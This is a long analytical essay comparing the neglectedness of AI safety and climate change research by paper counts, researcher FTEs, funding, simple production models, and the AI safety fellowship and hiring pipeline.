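In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used a similar method on ten conferences, including several on language technology and on AI ethics, to find out how often safety research deals with racism (8 of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race). Silva first selected possible safety and ethics papers, then removed those in which the topic was only a side note. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of the total, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%.

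A different language model repeated the work on a sample. The two models agreed 98% of the time on which papers to keep after the first pass, but only 85% of the time on whether the topic was central enough to count. The total of 1,282 could therefore easily be off by one or two hundred.

Comparing 14,000 climate papers with 1,282 safety papers gives a ratio of 11 to 1. Both counts include only papers in which the subject is central, so this is a better match than the 1.5 to 1 comparison above. Coverage still differs, because the climate search covers thousands of journals, while Silva's count covers ten conferences and leaves out workshops, journals and preprints (papers that researchers post online before peer review).

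It also leaves out research that companies publish only on their websites. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* collected 59 research posts from OpenAI and 86 from Anthropic. A reader pointed out that the collection missed posts on a separate Anthropic site for alignment research. Many of these posts would never appear at a conference.

Nobody seems to have measured how much strict safety research appears outside the ten conferences. If the whole literature is two or three times as large as the conference count, the ratio falls to between 4 and 5.5 to 1. But the climate figure may also be low. The updated data behind it contain more than 179,000 papers up to 2024, compared with 129,494 up to 2021. If the added papers all date from 2022 to 2024, that is about 16,500 a year, which would raise the ratio from 11 to 13.

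Looser definitions of AI safety give larger counts at similar conferences. *Brainrot* (2026) searched titles and abstracts for keywords and found more than 2,000 safety papers in 2025, about 12% of the papers it examined, which would make the ratio 7 to 1. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted safety and reliability together and looked only at generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. It found 1,178 such papers among 9,439 from selected companies and universities between January 2020 and March 2025, also about 12%. Counting reliability as safety seems to roughly double the field.

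The definition can also be too narrow. Silva found only 28 papers in six years on scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, biological risks, and *control* (keeping an AI system from causing harm even if it tries to). Climate researchers published about 3,000 times as many papers in that period. But those four topics are the part of AI safety most directly concerned with catastrophe, so they should be compared with a similar part of climate research, such as work on ice sheet collapse.

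### Most authors don't work at safety organisations

The analysis of three conferences also searched the safety papers' author affiliations and acknowledgements for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, 5 of the 9 papers had at least one match. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available text did, or 16%. The analysts think they missed around 10% of affiliations, which would hardly change the result.

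This is a serious problem for organisation counts like McAleese's, because five out of six safety papers at these conferences have no visible connection to a safety organisation. These papers presumably come mostly from professors and students at ordinary universities, and some come from companies that aren't considered safety organisations.

The climate estimate of 23,000 FTEs assumed that each paper has five authors and that a full-time researcher works on three papers a year. On the same assumptions, Silva's 1,282 papers represent about 2,100 FTEs in 2025. If 84% of that work happens outside the tracked organisations, it would add about 1,800 FTEs, three times McAleese's technical total of 604. Earlier estimates suggested he had missed only about 300 university researchers.

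The estimate of 1,800 is probably too high. Machine learning researchers may well write more than three papers a year, so each paper would represent less work. McAleese's list also already includes 131 FTEs in university groups, and some of their papers may be among those without a tracked link. But the estimate would have to be several times too high for the missing university researchers not to matter.

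Author counts also suggest that many people contribute only occasionally. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measured how often the safety and ethics communities work together, using papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. The papers had 20,690 distinct authors. Of these, 9,634 had written only about safety, and just 1,233 of that group had written two or more of the papers. Some of the others were probably students early in their careers, since the field was growing so quickly.

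Another 2,328 people had written at least two papers and used the vocabulary of both safety and ethics. Adding them gives at most about 3,600 repeat authors. Roytburg and Miller include robustness and explainability in safety, so their group is broader than Silva's. But their data lacks NeurIPS and ICML papers for 2025, which would have added many more people.

A count of AI safety researchers has to include authors outside the safety organisations if it is to use the same standard as the climate change count. Hardly any climate scientists work for an organisation that exists only to study climate change. Most are in university departments of geography, physics or biology, and the estimate of 23,000 FTEs includes them because of what they publish.

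Adding the 1,800 outside researchers to McAleese's 604 gives about 2,400 technical FTEs. The climate estimate is about ten times as large.

### Assessment authors and conference crowds

The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest thing AI safety has to an IPCC report. Governments commissioned it after a summit at Bletchley Park in the UK, and independent experts control its content. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists 92 authors. The IPCC has 664 experts working on its Seventh Assessment Report, about seven times as many.

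Those 92 names appear to include 32 members of an advisory panel. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) each nominated one panel member. The IPCC's experts, by contrast, draft or edit the chapters. Without the panel, the AI report has 60 authors and the ratio is 11 to 1.

IPCC authors also spend years on three volumes, while a new edition of the AI report comes out roughly once a year. Some of the AI report's authors don't work on AI safety, such as Daron Acemoglu, an economist best known for his research on why some countries are richer than others.

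Comparing everyone who took part would be worse. The abstract of the AI report mentions more than 100 contributors, while up to about 7,000 people may have worked on the last IPCC assessment. Most of those 7,000 were volunteer reviewers, and the AI report's "over 100" may not include reviewers at all. Even the number of authors is a poor measure of the size of the two fields, since the number of IPCC authors, at least, doesn't grow with the field.

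Conferences are open to more people, but their attendance figures have different problems. The European Geosciences Union (EGU 2026) reports that 22,497 people registered for its annual meeting in May 2026, and 20,027 of them came to Vienna. According to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm*, more than 800 researchers attended the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI in Paris. The ratio of EGU registrations to attendees in Paris is about 28 to 1.

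The Vienna meeting covers earthquakes, volcanoes and other planets as well as the climate. If a third of the participants worked on climate change, which is only a guess, the ratio would be about 9 to 1. The Paris conference also covers ethics, and many safety researchers prefer to present at a large machine learning conference such as NeurIPS.

The meeting's location also affects who attends. Austria, the host country, had 1,007 participants, on site and online combined, nearly as many as the 1,149 from the United States, according to EGU's breakdown by country. Yet the United States published more climate research than any other country between 1990 and 2021.

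### The matched ratios

The table below gives the comparisons that use roughly the same unit on both sides.

| What is counted | Climate change | AI safety | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, broad definitions, average for 2019 to 2024 | about 52,000 a year that mention the subject in the title, abstract or keywords | about 9,400 a year on making AI work as intended (ETO) | 5.5 to 1 |
| Papers, strict definitions | 14,000 in a year, mostly found by title (2024) | 1,282 at ten conferences (Silva, 2025) | 11 to 1 |
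| Researchers, FTEs | 15,000 to 40,000 core climate scientists (mid-2020s) | 900 to 2,400 (2025) | 6 to 44 to 1 |
| Researchers and policy staff, FTEs | 50,000 to 150,000 (mid-2020s) | 1,650 to 2,200 (September 2025) | 23 to 91 to 1 |
| Authors of the main assessment, people | 664 (IPCC, appointed in 2025) | 92 (Bengio and colleagues, 2026) | 7 to 1 |
| Participants at one large meeting, people | 22,497 at a meeting on all geosciences (2026) | more than 800 at a meeting on AI safety and ethics (2026) | up to 28 to 1 |

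The third row is the most relevant to someone choosing between research careers. Its range is wide because each end compares the lowest estimate for one field with the highest for the other. The middle of the climate range is about 23,000 and the middle of the AI range is about 1,500, so the best single guess is 15 to 1. The lower AI figure, 900, is the count from McAleese's technical list, adjusted for missing people. The upper figure, 2,400, includes the university researchers whose papers suggest that they work on safety. Neither includes everyone who studies AI policy, so the ratio is slightly too high.

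The gap is larger when policy staff are included, but that row is the least reliable. The climate figure is largely a guess at how many officials governments employ, and it includes anyone whose job is climate policy. For AI, McAleese counted only staff at a few specialist bodies, such as the European AI Office. If he had counted as broadly, including every official who writes or enforces rules for AI, the ratio would be smaller.

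The table has no row for people who put solutions into practice, because nobody has counted them for AI. Dividing the clean energy workforce by the number of AI safety researchers would repeat the mistake that produced the ratio of 1,450 to 1.

The choice of ratio makes a big difference to the argument from neglectedness. On 80,000 Hours' scoring scale, a ratio of 1,450 to 1 is worth 6.3 points, well above the charity's 4-point threshold for preferring one problem over another. A ratio of 15 to 1 is worth only 2.4 points, and even the highest ratio in the table, 91 to 1, is worth 3.9.

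AI safety is the more neglected field on every measure here, but headcount alone isn't enough to decide which field to join. Someone who thinks AI safety is clearly the better choice also needs to believe that its problems are larger or easier to make progress on.

### Is the gap closing?

AI safety is growing faster than climate research on every available measure, though the measures disagree about how much faster.

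| Measure | Period | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Climate papers, strict definition (Khojasteh and colleagues) | 2014 to 2021 | 7.3% |
| Participants at the geosciences meeting (EGU) | 2025 to 2026 | 6.5% |
| AI safety staff, technical (McAleese) | 2010 to 2025 | 21% |
| AI safety staff, non-technical (McAleese) | 2010 to 2025 | 30% |
| AI safety articles, broad definition (ETO) | 2018 to 2023 | 33% |
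| AI safety papers, keyword search (*Brainrot*) | 2022 to 2025 | about 50% |
| AI safety papers, strict definition (Silva) | 2020 to 2025 | 107% |

The strictest definition of AI safety gives the fastest growth, partly because it starts from only 34 papers. The ten conferences in Silva's sample also expanded, from 6,946 accepted papers in 2020 to 20,160 in 2025, so some of the increase would have happened even if safety's share had stayed the same. That share grew by about 67% a year, which is still very fast but well below the 107% annual growth in the number of safety papers.

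The classification rules may explain some of the rest. Silva counts research on protecting language models from malicious inputs as safety, but counts the same kind of work on narrow image-recognition models as reliability. Researchers who switched from image recognition to language models in the early 2020s could therefore look new to AI safety, because their later papers counted as safety even if their goals had not changed.

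Even so, labelling can't explain the whole increase. *Brainrot* used a looser keyword search, which found about 600 papers in 2022, compared with at most 126 by Silva's strict method. Even this looser count more than tripled in three years. Staff numbers have grown more slowly than papers, which fits the finding that most new papers come from outside the specialist organisations.

Climate research has also had periods of fast growth, though never as fast as this. Khojasteh and colleagues found that the number of papers grew by 15.7% a year from 1990 to 1995 and 15% a year from 2007 to 2014. Growth then slowed to 7.3% a year, a rate that doubles the number of papers roughly every ten years. Science as a whole grows by about 4% a year. According to *The overwhelming growth of climate change science*, many American climate scientists feared for their jobs and funding in 2025, but the effect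 on worldwide output wasn't yet clear.

Staff growth is the best guide to how the ratio of people will change. If AI safety staff grow by 25% a year and the number of climate scientists grows by 7.3%, the same rate as climate papers, the ratio will halve about every four and a half years. A ratio of 15 to 1 in 2025 would become about 7 to 1 in 2030. It would fall faster if each climate scientist is writing more papers, because the number of scientists would then be growing by less than 7.3% a year. It would fall more slowly if AI safety organisations ran short of money or of experienced people to train newcomers.

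## Are people a better measure of neglect than money?

Climate change has roughly 15 full-time researchers for every one in AI safety. In money, the gap can look far larger or somewhat smaller. Investors put a record $386 billion into renewable energy in the first half of 2025, according to Bloomberg figures cited by Donny Feng in an EA Forum essay. Donors will probably give AI safety about $1 billion in 2026. At an annual rate, the ratio is about 770 to 1.

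Nobody seems to publish a total for AI safety, so the $1 billion is an estimate. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, Macroscopic Ventures plans to give $100 million in 2026 and the Survival and Flourishing Fund $20 million to $40 million. The total on the website of Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, rose from $89 million to $266 million in the first half of the year, a pace of about $350 million a year. The bulletin describes Coefficient Giving as the biggest funder by far. If it gives at least as much as Longview, these four give more than $800 million a year. Some of this goes to other causes; the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave AI about $29 million of its $34.3 million in 2025, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). But the sum also leaves out smaller donors, governments and the AI companies themselves.

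The ratio of 770 to 1 has the same flaw as a comparison of solar installers with AI researchers. If each of the 23,000 core climate scientists costs $150,000 to $250,000 a year, the range assumed earlier for energy researchers, then climate research costs $3.5 billion to $5.8 billion a year, not counting satellites. That is about 3.5 to 6 times what donors give AI safety. On 80,000 Hours' scoring scale, the gap is worth 5.8 points when measured by renewable investment, 2.4 by number of researchers, and 1.1 to 1.5 by the cost of climate scientists. Only the renewable investment figure exceeds the 4-point threshold.

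### The case for counting people

Research depends on skilled people, who are hard to hire quickly. A lab can order a faster computer this month, but it still needs someone to notice that a result looks odd and work out why. In *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015), 80,000 Hours co-founder Benjamin Todd reports that the charity asked four biomedical professors how much yearly funding they would give up to gain one outstanding colleague. The lowest answer was about £100,000, and two put the value in the millions. Four people is a tiny sample, but their answers suggest that good researchers were scarcer than money in at least some labs.

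Pay also varies widely for similar work. Todd recalls in 80,000 Hours' *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* that the charity's staff started on about £15,000 a year. If an AI safety researcher leaves a university post that pays $100,000 for a company job that pays $500,000, spending on AI safety rises by $400,000 even if she continues the same project. Spending understates effort when work is unpaid. The IPCC pays its authors nothing, so its budget leaves out the 90 to 165 FTEs of work they probably do.

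Climate spending is also a flawed measure of neglect because the $386 billion went largely on things like solar panels, turbines and the labour to install them. That equipment cuts emissions, but its cost is a poor guide to how much one more climate scientist or policy analyst would add. Much of the money is investment that people expect to recover with a profit, whereas a grant to a research institute is not paid back.

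### The case for counting money

A headcount leaves out the resources people work with. Ten AI safety researchers with a large computing cluster can run experiments that ten with laptops can't, and a climate modeller without a supercomputer is similarly limited. A headcount also doesn't show whether a field can afford to grow. *Talent vs. funding constraints* describes two organisations that look identical by headcount, with ten staff each. One has $5 million a year and has spent a year failing to find anyone suitable, while the other has under $1 million and can't afford to hire the good applicants who write to it.

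Money also reflects some differences in skill, because employers usually pay an experienced researcher more than an intern. But Todd argued that the best biomedical researchers often produce far more than their colleagues for effectively the same pay, in which case a budget would understate their contribution.

The other advantage of money is that it puts different resources into one total. A lawsuit, a satellite and a year of someone's time all have a price, so a budget can add them together. In 80,000 Hours' 2021 talk *The growth of effective altruism*, Todd did this for several causes by valuing each person at $100,000 a year. But he also said he would often prefer a well-suited person in a key role to millions of dollars a year, and in some cases to more than $10 million. He had mostly senior roles in mind, so the two valuations are consistent, but they show that a single conversion rate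 can be wrong by a factor of 10 or 100 for the people who matter most.

### Talent gaps and funding overhangs

Effective altruism grew out of the question of how to spend money well, and many early members planned to *earn to give*, or take a well-paid job to donate some of the income. That made sense in about 2012, when the movement had plenty of interested people and very little money, according to 80,000 Hours.

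By 2015 Todd thought the balance had shifted. He proposed that a cause is short of a type of talent if one more paid worker with that talent would bring much more progress than extra funding equal to the worker's salary. AI safety seemed to meet this test. Elon Musk had recently given $10 million for research, and Open Philanthropy had added $1 million, which it thought was enough to fund the remaining good proposals. Todd knew of other large funders who wanted to support safety researchers but didn't think there were enough of them. Training took years, so higher salaries wouldn't help much. The main exception among the movement's causes was factory farming, where vegan charities had keen volunteers but no money to hire them.

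Open Philanthropy had concluded that climate policy and energy weren't very short of money. Yet Holden Karnofsky told Todd that the area was still important for talented people, and 80,000 Hours suggested that the large pools of funding might even create better opportunities for them. This is almost the reverse of the usual argument from neglectedness, since the money already in the field becomes a reason to join it.

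The idea of a general "talent gap" didn't last. In 2018, *EA doesn't have a talent gap* argued that talent gaps differ by cause, so earning to give could be an excellent choice for someone focused on poverty. Later that year, in *Think twice before talking about talent gaps*, 80,000 Hours accepted part of the blame for the confusion and explained that fields lack specific skills, not talent in general. AI safety, for example, needed machine learning researchers who could define new lines of work and people who could run a small non-profit. An organisation could be short of both money and skills, or it could have enough of both but be limited by how much time its managers had to supervise new staff.

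The same article explains why employers don't raise pay until the gap closes. Suppose an organisation has ten equally paid staff and needs to offer 10% more to attract an eleventh. If it raises everyone's pay to be fair, the raises add up to one old salary and the new hire earns 1.1 times that salary, so one extra person costs 2.1 times the old salary.

Organisations continued to report that people were scarcer than money. In a 2019 survey, they rated their shortage of talent at 3 out of 5 and their shortage of funding at 1, according to *Is EA bottlenecked*. Surveys like this probably understate the shortage of money, because they leave out groups that never found a funder.

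Todd's *Is effective altruism growing?* (80,000 Hours, July 2021) estimated that donors had committed $46 billion to the movement's causes. That sum had grown by about 37% a year since 2015, while the number of active members had recently grown by 10% to 20% a year, to about 7,400. Todd called the difference a "funding overhang" and illustrated it with rounded, partly invented numbers.

| | 2015 | 2021 |
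|---|---|---|
| Committed money | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| People | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| Cost of employing 30% of them at $100,000 each | $75 million | $225 million |
| Annual income from the money, at 2% | $200 million | $1,000 million |
| **Income left over each year** | **$125 million** | **$775 million** |

About $16.5 billion of the $46 billion was the wealth of the team behind FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. Without that money, the $775 million in the table falls to $445 million, a drop of more than 40%, even if every member stays. Because funding can change this much in a week, it is a poor measure of neglect to use when planning a 40-year career.

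By then, Todd had withdrawn both phrases. In his October 2021 talk, he said that "talent constrained" had wrongly made jobs sound easy to get, and that "funding overhang" had done the same for grants. He preferred to say that plenty of money was available for projects that met a very high standard.

The wealth created by AI has restarted the debate. *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, from December 2025, reports that many people in the AI industry intend to donate, and that an Anthropic IPO could free up much of their money. Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, warns of a possible "funding shock" and asks how much of the new money AI safety could use well. He cites an estimate that new philanthropic spending across all causes could reach $37 billion to $100 billion a year. Even 1% of the lower figure would increase current donations to AI safety by more than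 a third.

### A model with people and money

A simple model shows how the two inputs affect each other. Let R be a field's research output in a year, L the number of people in it, and K the money it spends on everything else, such as computers and laboratories. Then:

R = A × L^a × K^(1−a)

A stands for how productive the field is overall, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much output depends on people. If a is 0.5, hiring 1% more people raises output by about 0.5%. One more person adds:

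aR/L = a × A × (K/L)^(1−a)

The right-hand side depends on K/L, the money available per person. If a field doubles both its people and its money, the next recruit still adds exactly as much as before.

Consider two invented fields with a = 0.5 and A = 1, and with K measured in millions of dollars.

| | Field X | Field Y |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Money for everything else | $1,000 million | $250 million |
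| Output | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Added by one more person | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Added by $100,000 more | 0.05 | 0.2 |

Field X is more neglected when measured by headcount, and Field Y when measured by money. The headcount ranking is right for workers, since a new worker adds four times as much in X as in Y, and the money ranking is right for donations, which do four times as much in Y as in X. If salaries are $100,000, a worker in X adds ten times as much as a donation equal to the salary, so X is also short of talent by Todd's 2015 test. In Y the donation adds more than the worker, so someone who could earn enough to give away $100,000 a year would do more good there as a donor.

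Headcount can still mislead a job-seeker. Suppose Field X loses most of its funding and has $40 million left for everything except people. It still has a quarter as many people as Y, but its output falls to 200 and one more person now adds 0.1, less than in Y. A recruit would add the same amount to either field if X had $62.5 million, because both would then have $62,500 per person. Conversely, a large inflow of donations to AI safety would make a recruit there more valuable. With a = 0.5, doubling K without hiring anyone raises the value of the next recruit by about 41%.

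A recruit needs only the headcount, L, if the benefit of research grows with the logarithm of R, as in the curve behind the 1/N rule. One more person then adds ka/L, where k is a constant, and K doesn't matter. One more dollar adds k(1−a)/K, so a donor can ignore the headcount. How well each measure works on its own therefore depends on how quickly the returns to research diminish, which nobody has measured well in either field.

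Even in this case, the value of a matters. People may count for less in AI safety because experiments need so much computing power. If a were 0.5 there and 0.75 in climate research, a headcount ratio of 15 to 1 would give an AI safety recruit an advantage of only 10 to 1. These values are invented, but a real difference between the fields seems plausible.

The model assumes, too optimistically, that a field can always make up for missing computers with more people, or the other way round. In practice, an experiment may need a fixed amount of each. The model also leaves out inputs such as management and experienced mentors. AI safety lacks such mentors, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*.

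### Is neglect a weak guide?

All this assumes that scarce inputs are valuable, but some climate analysts doubt that scarcity is much help in choosing a cause. *Climate change questions for Johannes Ackva and John Halstead* (Freeman, 2021) invited EA Forum readers to question two researchers who had studied climate philanthropy. Halstead agreed that climate change isn't neglected but called this "a bit of a weak steer" for deciding whether to work on it. He wrote that AI safety was more neglected but that he had almost no idea how to make progress on it, while climate change offered a fairly clear path. When the stakes are high, he wanted people to work out directly which cause does more good for the same effort.

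Ackva didn't make this argument in the discussion. He thought one more climate scientist was unlikely to have much effect on climate progress, which is closer to what one would conclude from a headcount.

The best reply to Halstead is that his doubt is about tractability, which the standard formula already includes. His objection works against anyone who cites only a small headcount. At a ratio of 15 to 1, AI safety loses its advantage if doubling its workforce would solve less than a fifteenth as much of its problem as doubling climate research would solve of climate change. Someone who sees no way to make progress on AI safety could easily believe that. Halstead's answer also dates from 2021, and the number of AI safety papers at ten leading conferences has since risen above a thousand a year. Researchers have clearly found things to work on, though the number of papers doesn't show whether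 their work has made anyone safer.

Direct estimates are also difficult. To say how much $1 million would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, an analyst still has to guess how large the risk is and how much work would remove it. *Cause prioritization* suggests that neglectedness may help in scanning thousands of possible causes, but that it is only a rough sign of tractability, and that directly assessing what more resources would do is often easier. With only two fields to compare, a direct assessment is worth attempting.

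### Should we judge neglect by results?

Some people who want effective altruists to do more about climate change would measure neglect by results. They would call climate change neglected until global emissions are falling steadily, however many people work on it. They compare it to a war, in which nobody would refuse to enlist just because the army already has many soldiers.

Measuring neglect by the harm that remains has an advantage over counting inputs, because a thousand people who promote a useless policy raise the headcount but do nothing for the climate. But the measure fails for problems that nobody can solve, since a severe one would always count as neglected and keep drawing in people who couldn't help. Slow progress after decades of work may also mean that the easy tasks are finished, so the next worker would achieve less. The standard formula already counts remaining harm as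 part of a problem's scale, which is a better place for it.

AI safety also has no measure of progress equivalent to tonnes of carbon dioxide. Researchers can measure how often a model cheats on a test, but they have no agreed number for how far the world is from safe AI, so they can't rank the two fields by results.

### Neglected niches in crowded fields

*There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* (Linsefors and Ace, 2023) argues for counting the resources behind each solution instead of each problem. For instance, hundreds of millions of dollars a year go towards preventing nuclear war, but very little of that money supports research on how to feed people if smoke from burning cities blocks the sun. Halstead likewise thought that nuclear power and carbon capture, which traps carbon dioxide and stores it underground, were neglected parts of climate work.

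Such niches are hard to identify from outside. Linsefors and Ace gave rainforest protection as their climate example, thinking that only a few organisations worked on it. Ackva replied that this was "very wrong", because almost nothing in climate philanthropy is as well funded as natural solutions. Another reader, who works in biotechnology, warned that an approach within a crowded field may be unpopular for a good reason. A firm that makes an unusual kind of sensor can seem to have no competitors if one overlooks the other tests that do the same job.

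Narrowing the problem also shrinks the benefit. A niche with 1% of core climate scientists has about 230 people, but if it offers 1% of the possible benefit, one more person there achieves no more than in the average climate job. On the logarithmic model, the niche would need to offer 15% of the benefit to cancel a 15 to 1 advantage for AI safety. AI safety has niches too, including the topics closest to catastrophe, so a fair comparison is between the best opening in each field.

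Todd and the researcher Carl Shulman both replied that the choice of problem usually matters more than the choice of solution. Shulman thought even exceptional choices within a field rarely make as much difference as moving to a better field. Todd still wanted 1% to 5% of the people focused on existential risk to work on the most neglected and promising climate solutions. Todd's position seems about right, but the evidence comes mainly from global health, where researchers can measure what a programme achieves, and nobody has comparable data for AI safety.

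### When more people make each other more useful

Returns don't always diminish. Feng argues that many fields follow an S-shaped curve, in which progress is slow at first, speeds up as each addition makes the others more productive, and then levels off. He thinks solar power is in the middle stage. It attracts enormous investment but supplies only about 7% of the world's electricity, and more investment lowers costs and helps build the storage and power lines that later panels need. A donor who avoided solar because it looks crowded might miss the most productive years.

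The example is partly convincing. Solar panels have tended to get cheaper by a roughly constant percentage each time total capacity doubles, so each additional panel lowers the price by less. But the saving applies to more panels as the market grows, so the overall benefit of one more panel may fall much more slowly than 1/N. Feng gives a better reply, which is that somebody else is more likely to make the same investment anyway in a well-funded field. The example also concerns panels, and doesn't show that the ten-thousandth solar researcher is more useful than the thousandth.

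In very small fields, the problem is getting started. The first people have no textbooks or experienced colleagues, and they have to persuade donors who have never heard of the subject. If a topic needs 20 people before it produces anything useful, the sixth person achieves nothing directly. Some of the newest topics in AI safety may still be at this stage. But a topic can't reach 20 people without its early members, so they deserve part of the credit for what later ones achieve. A funder who can hire the other 15 people at once can avoid much of the difficulty.

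### Differences in ability

A headcount counts every worker equally, though some achieve much more than others. 80,000 Hours notes that one person in a senior White House position might achieve as much as thousands of others. If a few people do most of the useful work, the number of workers is a poor measure of how much work gets done.

Both fields have exceptional people, who distort the headcount ratio only if one field has proportionally more of them. If the average AI safety researcher were three times as productive as the average climate scientist, a headcount ratio of 15 climate scientists to 1 AI safety researcher would be 5 to 1 in effective labour. There is no good evidence for a difference of that size in either direction.

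For an individual, ability matters more than a shortage of workers, which helps only those who have the missing skills. 80,000 Hours points out that a typical hiring process accepts 1% to 10% of applicants. An employer that accepted three times that share would still turn most of them away.

### Choosing a measure

For someone choosing a career, the number of people is a better measure of neglect than money, provided she counts those who do the kind of work she would do. A lawyer learns little from the number of machine learning researchers. She also needs to know whether employers have money for new posts, since a small headcount may mean that nobody can afford to hire.

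A donor should look at money, including what other donors are about to give. A billionaire also has to consider how much their own gift would lower the value of the next dollar, an effect that someone giving $10,000 can ignore. Todd said in a 2021 talk that the world spent about $35 billion a year on green energy research, and thought donors could add billions with probably similar returns. If returns are logarithmic, an extra $1 billion would lower the value of the next dollar there by about 3%, but would halve it in AI safety, where it would double what donors give.

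Governments need to measure both people and money because they can change both. They fund laboratories and computing centres, and pay for many of the university places that train researchers. In the model with a = 0.5, doubling the money for everything except people increases research by 41%, while doubling the number of researchers as well increases it by 100%. Governments also have to deal with the whole problem, not just the next step, so they have the most reason to track results such as emissions alongside the inputs.

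## How many more people could AI safety employ productively?

AI safety could probably take on and properly supervise about 500 to 660 newcomers over the next year, but at least 2,000 people are likely to finish the field's research programmes in 2026. Even so, organisations with money to spend can't fill posts, because they mostly want experienced staff and the programmes mostly train beginners.

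### From a first course to a job

Most newcomers go through a series of short programmes. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a forum post updated in September 2026, sorts these into four stages. The first is a weekend hackathon or a reading group, which anyone can join. The second is an introductory course, such as those run by the training organisation BlueDot, and the third is the newcomer's first research project, done under a mentor. The last stage before a job is a competitive fellowship, such as those at MATS or Anthropic, in which an established researcher supervises the newcomer for a few months and the programme pays a stipend.

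Few applicants get into the fellowships. The acceptance rates below come from the organisers of two programmes, MATS and Pivotal, and from cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), which takes its rates from a guide published in May.

| Programme | Share of applicants accepted |
|---|---|
| Part-time remote programmes | close to 20% |
| Selective full-time programmes | 3% to 10% |
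| MATS, summer 2026 | about 5.5% (120 offers to 2,200 applicants) |
| Pivotal | about 3% |
| Anthropic Fellows | about 1.6% |

These rates make the field look harder to enter than it is, since the same people apply to many programmes. Someone with a 3% chance at each of ten programmes has a 26% chance of at least one offer, if the decisions are independent. In practice the programmes select for similar things, so some people get several offers and others get none. Applying also takes time. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), one applicant recorded spending 22 hours on the MATS application alone. If the roughly 600 people who reached the last round for summer 2026 each spent that long, together they spent almost eight years of full-time work applying for 120 places.

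A spring 2026 review of hiring and training in AI safety gives the broadest account of where people get stuck. Its author expects 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to finish research programmes this year, and says many programmes admit fewer than 3% of applicants. Many also take fewer people than they have room for. Reviewers with thousands of applications have little time for each one, and even the best assessments predict job performance only moderately well, so programmes probably reject some people who would have done good work.

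The review's author points out most of its weaknesses. She had been around the field for only four months, and she relied heavily on what MATS and a few grantmakers at Coefficient Giving had published. The acceptance rates come from her own unpublished research, and she doesn't explain the estimate of 2,000 to 2,500. The latest headcount she found was from 2023.

### Why don't 2,000 graduates double the field?

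MATS says about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety. If 80% of 2,000 graduates stayed, 1,600 people would join in a year, more than doubling the count of 1,100 FTEs. But the number of technical staff has grown by only about 21% a year. The gap could exist because the count is too low, some people graduate more than once, or many graduates fail to find a lasting post. The evidence points mostly to a shortage of posts.

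Undercounting explains little, because even with the people the count misses, the field had an estimated 1,650 to 2,200 FTEs in September 2025. Adding 1,600 newcomers in a year would still enlarge it by 73% to 97%.

Repeat fellowships explain a bit more. Christopher Clay, in *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, checked the profiles of 647 participants in nine of the more advanced programmes. Of these, 12.4% had done another fellowship beforehand and 11.1% did one afterwards. If 12.4% of 2,000 graduates had done a fellowship before, about 1,750 would be new to fellowships. The true number is probably lower, because people often leave less prestigious programmes off their LinkedIn profiles. Only 6.9% of MATS fellows went on to another fellowship, compared with 20.2% at ERA, a programme in Cambridge. One of the people in ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* already had a doctorate in alignment and had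 completed two other fellowships, including MATS.

If a field of 1,650 to 2,200 FTEs grows by 21% to 30% in a year, it creates 350 to 660 posts. If 5% to 10% of existing staff also leave, there are about 430 to 880 openings in total. Even if new graduates filled every opening, only a quarter to a half of the 1,750 would get one.

Clay's placement figure looks much better than this. He estimated that around 80% of the alumni in his data still worked in AI safety, though he did so quickly and without formally defining what counted. His data also cover only the third to a half of all alumni who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and people who have left the field have less reason to mention it. If the missing alumni were half as likely to have stayed as those in his data, the overall share would be 53% to 60%.

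The MATS figure is no safer to apply to everyone else. MATS's more careful wording limits the 80% to people who graduated before 2025, who have had longer to find work and faced fewer competitors. A later MATS advertisement omits the date and refers to "about 80% of alumni". MATS is also one of the most prestigious programmes, so employers may trust its graduates more, and some graduates would have found jobs without it.

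The answer also depends on what counts as "working in AI safety". Five months after a 2024 MATS programme, 61% of those who had stayed on for its extension phase were working on safety full-time and another 22% were doing some related work. A third of the group were doing independent research, which a count of organisations' staff often misses.

A newer survey of 123 MATS alumni doesn't settle the matter. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer. The breakdown by cohort implies that about 95% of respondents work at AI safety organisations, while the written summary gives 50% to 80% or more. The breakdown also implies that about four-fifths work at leading AI companies. That is hard to believe, because MATS elsewhere reports just over 200 of its 450 alumni at a list of employers that includes government bodies and non-profits as well as AI companies.

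*Anthropic Fellows Program 2026* reports that over 40% of Anthropic's first group of fellows joined the company full-time. But a large company that trains people partly to hire them can place a much larger share of its fellows than a small charity can. The 2,000 graduates probably also include many from part-time programmes, some of whom are students who go back to their degrees. Nobody seems to have followed a whole year's graduates from all the programmes, including those who left.

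### Too few people to supervise the rest

John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, and many told him that each experienced researcher can supervise only a few beginners before the quality of the work suffers. An organisation can therefore have money for five juniors and still hire none. It looks instead for someone who can choose a problem and work on it alone, and it relies on recommendations from people it knows, because a bad hire would use up supervision it can't spare.

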